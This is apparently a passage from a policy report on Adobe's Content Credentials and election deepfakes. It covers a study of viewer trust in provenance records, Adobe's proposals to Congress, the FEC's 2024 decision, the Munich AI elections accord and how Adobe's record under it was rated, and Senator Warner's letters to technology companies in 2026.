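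### What viewers make of credentials

Before he addressed the Senate, Parsons had co-written a study of how people react to provenance information, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, from the University of Washington, the BBC and Adobe, showed 595 American and British adults a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with a claim about each one. They then saw the same posts with an icon that opened the provenance record, and rated them again.

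The records helped most against composites, which are fakes that combine two or more pictures or videos. Agreement with false claims about these composites fell by 0.92 points for entertainment posts and 0.82 points for national and political posts, but participants still ended up about a point away from the correct answer.

About half of the participants saw only complete, valid records. The rest saw a mixed feed, in which some records were incomplete and others were invalid because of tampering. A record can become incomplete when someone edits the file in a program that doesn't support the standard. The average change in agreement was as follows.

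| Record shown with the post | Claim was true | Claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| In order, in a feed with no faulty records | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| In order, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The first row weakens the claim that credentials dispel doubt. When every record was in order, people became more doubtful of false claims but believed true ones no more than before (the 0.02 is not statistically significant). Honest posts were believed slightly more only when they appeared alongside faulty records. An invalid record lowered belief in a true claim by more than a point. Feng and colleagues attribute this to people confusing the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

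The design has some weaknesses. No group rated the posts twice without credentials, so a second look may account for part of the change. Each faulty record also went with particular posts, so the rows of the table compare partly different material. However, different people saw the same honest news article with different records. Agreement changed by 0.43 points less favourably among those who saw an incomplete record than among those who saw one in order, so the choice of posts doesn't fully explain the harm to honest media.

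Real voters would probably react less, so both the benefits and the harms would be smaller. The experiment introduced participants to the icon and showed them each post in turn, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never click on it. C2PA's current rules also discourage software from displaying information from a failed credential, which should prevent the penalty in the last row for some non-deceptive pictures.

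Later experiments have mostly tested plain AI labels, which matter here because platforms often display a credential as one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images, reviews several of these experiments. In one, labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. Another, by Wittenberg and colleagues, found that labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images. But every image in that experiment was AI-generated and misleading, so it couldn't test how a label affects belief in an honest picture like Parsons' retouched handshake.

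## The Munich accord and the rules Adobe asked for

Credentials can't help voters if campaigns don't attach them to their material or platforms remove them. A law could address both problems, and Parsons asked for one at the end of his November 2023 statement to the Senate. Three months later, Adobe signed the Munich accord, in which technology companies voluntarily promised to act against election deepfakes.

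### Four recommendations to Congress

Parsons asked Congress to consider making campaigns include Content Credentials and digital provenance in their online communications. He also wanted a law to keep provenance attached to a file wherever it goes, so that a platform couldn't strip it. Third, he recommended that federal agencies such as the Election Assistance Commission publish best practices for the thousands of state and local systems that run American elections, and encourage them to use and require provenance in campaign content. Finally, he wanted the House and Senate to set an example by embedding provenance in their own digital content.

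The duty to preserve provenance would probably have mattered most, because platforms lost it so often, but it is hard to draft. Platforms routinely compress uploaded pictures, which breaks the match with the credential. To comply usefully, a platform would have to check the old credential and sign a new one that records the compression, as an editing program does. Parsons' statement doesn't address this.

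None of the four recommendations would have required the makers of AI image generators, including Adobe, to label what their tools produce. Parsons wrote that people who set out to deceive the public could be "held liable for the misuse of digital editing technology", which puts the responsibility on the tool's user. Adobe also stood to benefit from a law requiring campaigns to use a technology it had helped create. However, the standard is open, the code is free, and Adobe told the election regulator that "similar provenance technology" would be acceptable.

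### The Federal Election Commission's answer

That regulator was the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned it to apply an existing law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. The group wanted penalties for deceptive deepfakes that carried no clear disclosure. Adobe went considerably further in its comment on the petition that October, asking for provenance in all federal campaign materials and advertising, including honest ones, and a duty to preserve it.

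The commission received more than 2,000 comments and took until 19 September 2024 to decide. It voted three to one, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. In its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC reasoned that existing law is "technology neutral" and so already applies to fraud committed with AI. It adopted an interpretive rule saying so and chose to handle the rest case by case. The decision therefore did not require campaigns to attach provenance or platforms to keep it.

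The existing law is narrow, though. It bars candidates and their agents from damaging an opponent by pretending to speak for that opponent or party, and it bars anyone from posing as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, the commission's chairman described how, in 2000, a Republican congressional campaign attacked its Democratic opponent in a letter on the local Democrats' letterhead. The offence was disguising who had sent it. In Cooksey's reading, an ad that fabricates an opponent's words generally doesn't break this law if it properly identifies its source. Ken Paxton's ad with the synthetic Talarico would also be outside the law, as long as it named who was behind it.

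Cooksey mainly argued that the commission can make only the rules it needs to carry out the law Congress wrote. This applies at least as strongly to Adobe's request, since a ban on impersonating an opponent gives the commission little basis for requiring every campaign to attach an edit history to its photographs. His free-speech argument is weaker against Adobe, because provenance is a form of disclosure. He objected to banning deceptive AI ads partly because less restrictive alternatives exist, and he cited a Supreme Court ruling that treats disclosure as one of them.

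Although Adobe wanted a mandate, he also used its comment as evidence that no rule was needed. He quoted the company on how people "can make an informed decision" about AI-edited content, and he cited the CAI, which by Adobe's count had nearly 2,000 voluntary members, as proof that the private sector was willing to take the lead.

Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), two commissioners who welcomed the interpretive rule, doubted in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* that a "rogue actor" would obey a disclaimer requirement the way a candidate's campaign would. A provenance requirement has the same weakness. It might have covered the Harris campaign's photograph in Detroit, where a credential could have helped, but it wouldn't have made the man behind the Biden robocall attach one to his audio. The two commissioners hoped Congress would pass a broader law and noted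 that more than a dozen states had passed laws on AI in campaign ads that year.

In 2024 Adobe also lobbied a second regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, which had proposed a rule on disclosing AI-generated content in political ads. Radio Ink's *Adobe Advocates For FCC AI Ad Disclosure Rule, With A Catch* (2024) reports that Adobe urged the commission's staff to build Content Credentials into the rule. Broadcasters objected to the burden. The public could reply until 11 October, so a final rule could hardly have taken effect before the election on 5 November.

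In California, two speakers told the state's political ethics regulator, the FPPC, that credentials may work best if the Legislature requires them. They also said that nobody can fake a credential, but that claim is too strong, since a Nikon camera signed an AI image.

### What the companies signed in Munich

Adobe and 19 other companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. The group, which included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, later grew to 27. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not join.

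The companies agreed to act against "Deceptive AI Election Content". *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) defines this as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that misrepresent how candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election look, sound or act. The definition also covers AI-generated material that gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

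The Biden robocall fits this definition. The edited Rahul Gandhi speech doesn't, because cutting out the word "not" didn't require AI, although the signatories acknowledged that such cheapfakes can serve the same purposes. Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd also falls outside it, since the photograph was real. The accord therefore targeted fakes and did little about the liar's dividend beyond letting companies count work on "certifying the authenticity of content" toward their commitments.

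It also excluded models and demos intended for research or primarily for business customers, on the grounds that these pose different risks. But business customers can include advertising agencies, so a political consultant could make a misleading ad with a product the accord didn't cover.

The signatories set seven goals: preventing deceptive content, attaching provenance, detecting fakes, responding to incidents, evaluating the results together, raising public awareness and building society's resilience. They also made eight commitments that ran "through 2024". They would develop technology such as watermarks, signed metadata and detection software, and assess their own models for election risks. Companies with platforms would seek to detect deceptive content and "appropriately address" it. All signatories would share tools and best practices, tell the public what they were doing, consult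 civil society and academics, and support public education.

Most of these promises leave companies much discretion. The goal is to attach provenance "where appropriate and technically feasible", and companies only had to be "working toward" machine-readable labels on realistic AI output. As O'Brien and Swenson (2024) point out in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, no company promised to ban or remove deepfakes. The signatories also acknowledged that no solution or combination of solutions, including metadata, watermarks and detection, can fully remove the risk. Adobe signed this text, which treats detection and provenance as complementary, three months after Parsons had told senators that detection was "not the answer".

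The accord included little of what Parsons had asked Congress for. It didn't bind campaigns, and it left platforms free to strip credentials, since it listed reading provenance data only as something their detection work "might include". But Adobe agreed to work toward labelling its generator's output and to assess its models for election risks, neither of which Parsons had proposed for AI companies.

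Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, spoke for the company at the launch. "Transparency builds trust," he said in the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024). He called for media literacy campaigns to teach people that they can't trust everything they see online and that tools exist to help them. Parsons had given the senators similar advice about education, but he seems to have made no public comment on the accord.

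### Adobe's record under the accord

In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Adobe's chief executive nine questions about how the company was carrying out the accord. Warner (2024) asked, for example, how Adobe attached credentials, what it had done to help candidates use them, and how victims of impersonation could report misuse of its AI products.

Adobe described its work up to September 2024 in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. It was attaching credentials to images made with Firefly and letting people add them to their own work in Photoshop and Lightroom. It had released an open-source video player that displays credentials, helped the CAI grow to more than 3,300 members, and supported a CAI media literacy curriculum for students. It had also helped party conventions add verifiable attribution to official campaign materials created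 there.

The convention work came closest to Parsons' first recommendation, because the parties did voluntarily what he had wanted the law to require. Adobe did not say how many items the parties signed or how many voters saw a credential, so it is hard to tell whether the work made any difference.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated the signatories on what they had reported about each commitment. The centre used the replies to Warner, the accord's progress page, and answers to its own December 2024 request. Twelve companies answered that request, but Adobe did not. The final rating for each commitment is the best it received across the three sources.

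| Commitment | Adobe's reply to Warner | Progress page | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce the risk | Met | Met | Met |
| Assess its own models | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Detect deceptive content | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Address deceptive content | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Cooperate across the industry | Met | Met | Met |
| Be transparent with the public | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
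| Engage civil society and experts | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Support public awareness | Met | Met | Met |

Adobe's final ratings are the same as those for its reply to Senator Warner. The company disclosed more in answering his questions than in its reporting under the accord.

The ratings measure reporting more than conduct. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, and its lowest rating covers both a failure to report and a lack of progress, so Adobe may have assessed Firefly for election risks without reporting it. The good ratings are also uncertain, since the Brennan Center gave Adobe full credit for engaging civil society even though, according to the appendix, the company listed no specific collaborators.

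The centre gave Adobe only a partial rating on the third commitment, partly because of its doubts about detection. Adobe had told Warner that detection tools weren't accurate enough yet and that it would use them once reliable ones were available. In the meantime its stock-image marketplace, Adobe Stock, read provenance identifiers and required contributors to label AI-generated work. Counting those doubts against Adobe seems a little harsh, because the accord allowed companies to detect deceptive content by reading identifiers or by letting creators disclose their use of AI, and Adobe reported doing both. But Adobe didn't mention content moderation or any check on what contributors declared, and Parsons' argument about error rates doesn't excuse those gaps.

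Adobe lost marks on the fourth commitment because it had no policy rules directly addressing elections or misinformation. Anthropic, another signatory, reported that it had tightened its usage policy in May 2024 to prohibit election interference.

### The dispute over voluntary pledges

On the day of the signing, the advocacy group Free Press dismissed the accord as "more empty promises" in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). The Brennan Center, which had praised the companies for signing, later criticised the accord for having no agreed measures of progress, no compulsory reports and no way for outsiders to audit a company's claims. Companies could therefore gain goodwill by signing without showing what they had done, and fewer than half sent a report to the accord's website. The Brennan Center wants the signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits.

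A voluntary pledge can include regular reporting. Adobe signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in June 2022, and its report under that code has a section on its response during elections.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the looser approach, telling O'Brien and Swenson that the accord was not an attempt to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". The two reporters think the accord's vagueness probably helped win over such a varied group of companies. *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, accepts the complaints about enforcement as valid "but also beside the point". It argues that nobody had a complete solution, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections.

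The FEC's record supports Bruegel on timing, since the commission took 14 months just to decide against writing a rule. The accord also covered companies and elections that American campaign law could not, and it may have prompted some action. LinkedIn reported that it had begun showing credentials on pictures and videos to further the accord's goals. But no platform kept the credential in The Washington Post's test a year later. Bruegel's defence depends on the urgency of 2024, so it is a much weaker justification for relying on unenforced promises in 2026.

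### Warner's second letter and the call to renew

The companies' commitments expired at the end of 2024. In February 2025, the Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections with 25 representatives of technology companies, government, academia and civil society. A year later, with the midterms approaching, Warner was still relying on the 2024 text.

On 16 March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner wrote to Adobe and 16 other companies, this time including Midjourney. He called voluntary efforts such as C2PA and the accord imperfect and no substitute for federal legislation, but said that they and state laws were "some of the only meaningful interventions" in place before the vote (Warner, 2026). His office's announcement, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), mentions AI-generated videos of a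 senator and a Senate candidate that the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released the week before. Parsons' proposed rule for campaigns could have applied to an official party committee like this one.

Warner asked Adobe to attach credentials and other signals, including "prominent visible watermarks", to any media made with its products, and to require the same in its licences for companies that resell its tools. He wanted Adobe to share its detection methods with platforms and trustworthy news organisations, and to set up rapid-response channels for independent media to check suspect material. He also asked it to devote resources to finding impersonation campaigns and warning the victims promptly.

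Some of this conflicts with Parsons' position. Taken literally, the request for visible marks would require one on both the retouched handshake and a wholly invented scene, which is the confusion he had warned the senators about. Sharing detection methods also requires more confidence in detection than Adobe had expressed to Warner two years earlier. But a company is much more likely to recognise its own generator's output than fakes from any source, so Adobe could help with this without giving up its general doubts. Adobe doesn't appear to have published a reply.

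On 17 June 2026, 24 civil rights, voting and other groups asked technology companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections and to publish information on how they carry them out. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), the groups also ask toolmakers for durable provenance data, such as watermarks and C2PA credentials. Platforms would read this data and label content as AI-generated, AI-modified or human-created. These labels would at least distinguish the retouched handshake from the invented one, though voters wouldn't know from "AI-modified" what had changed.

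The groups complained that several platforms had rolled back their election programmes over the previous year and a half. In October, senior Democrats in Congress also warned social media companies and AI developers of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). Thirteen days before the vote, Warner said that technology companies had failed to keep their promises on deepfakes and that he had written to 25 of them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*).
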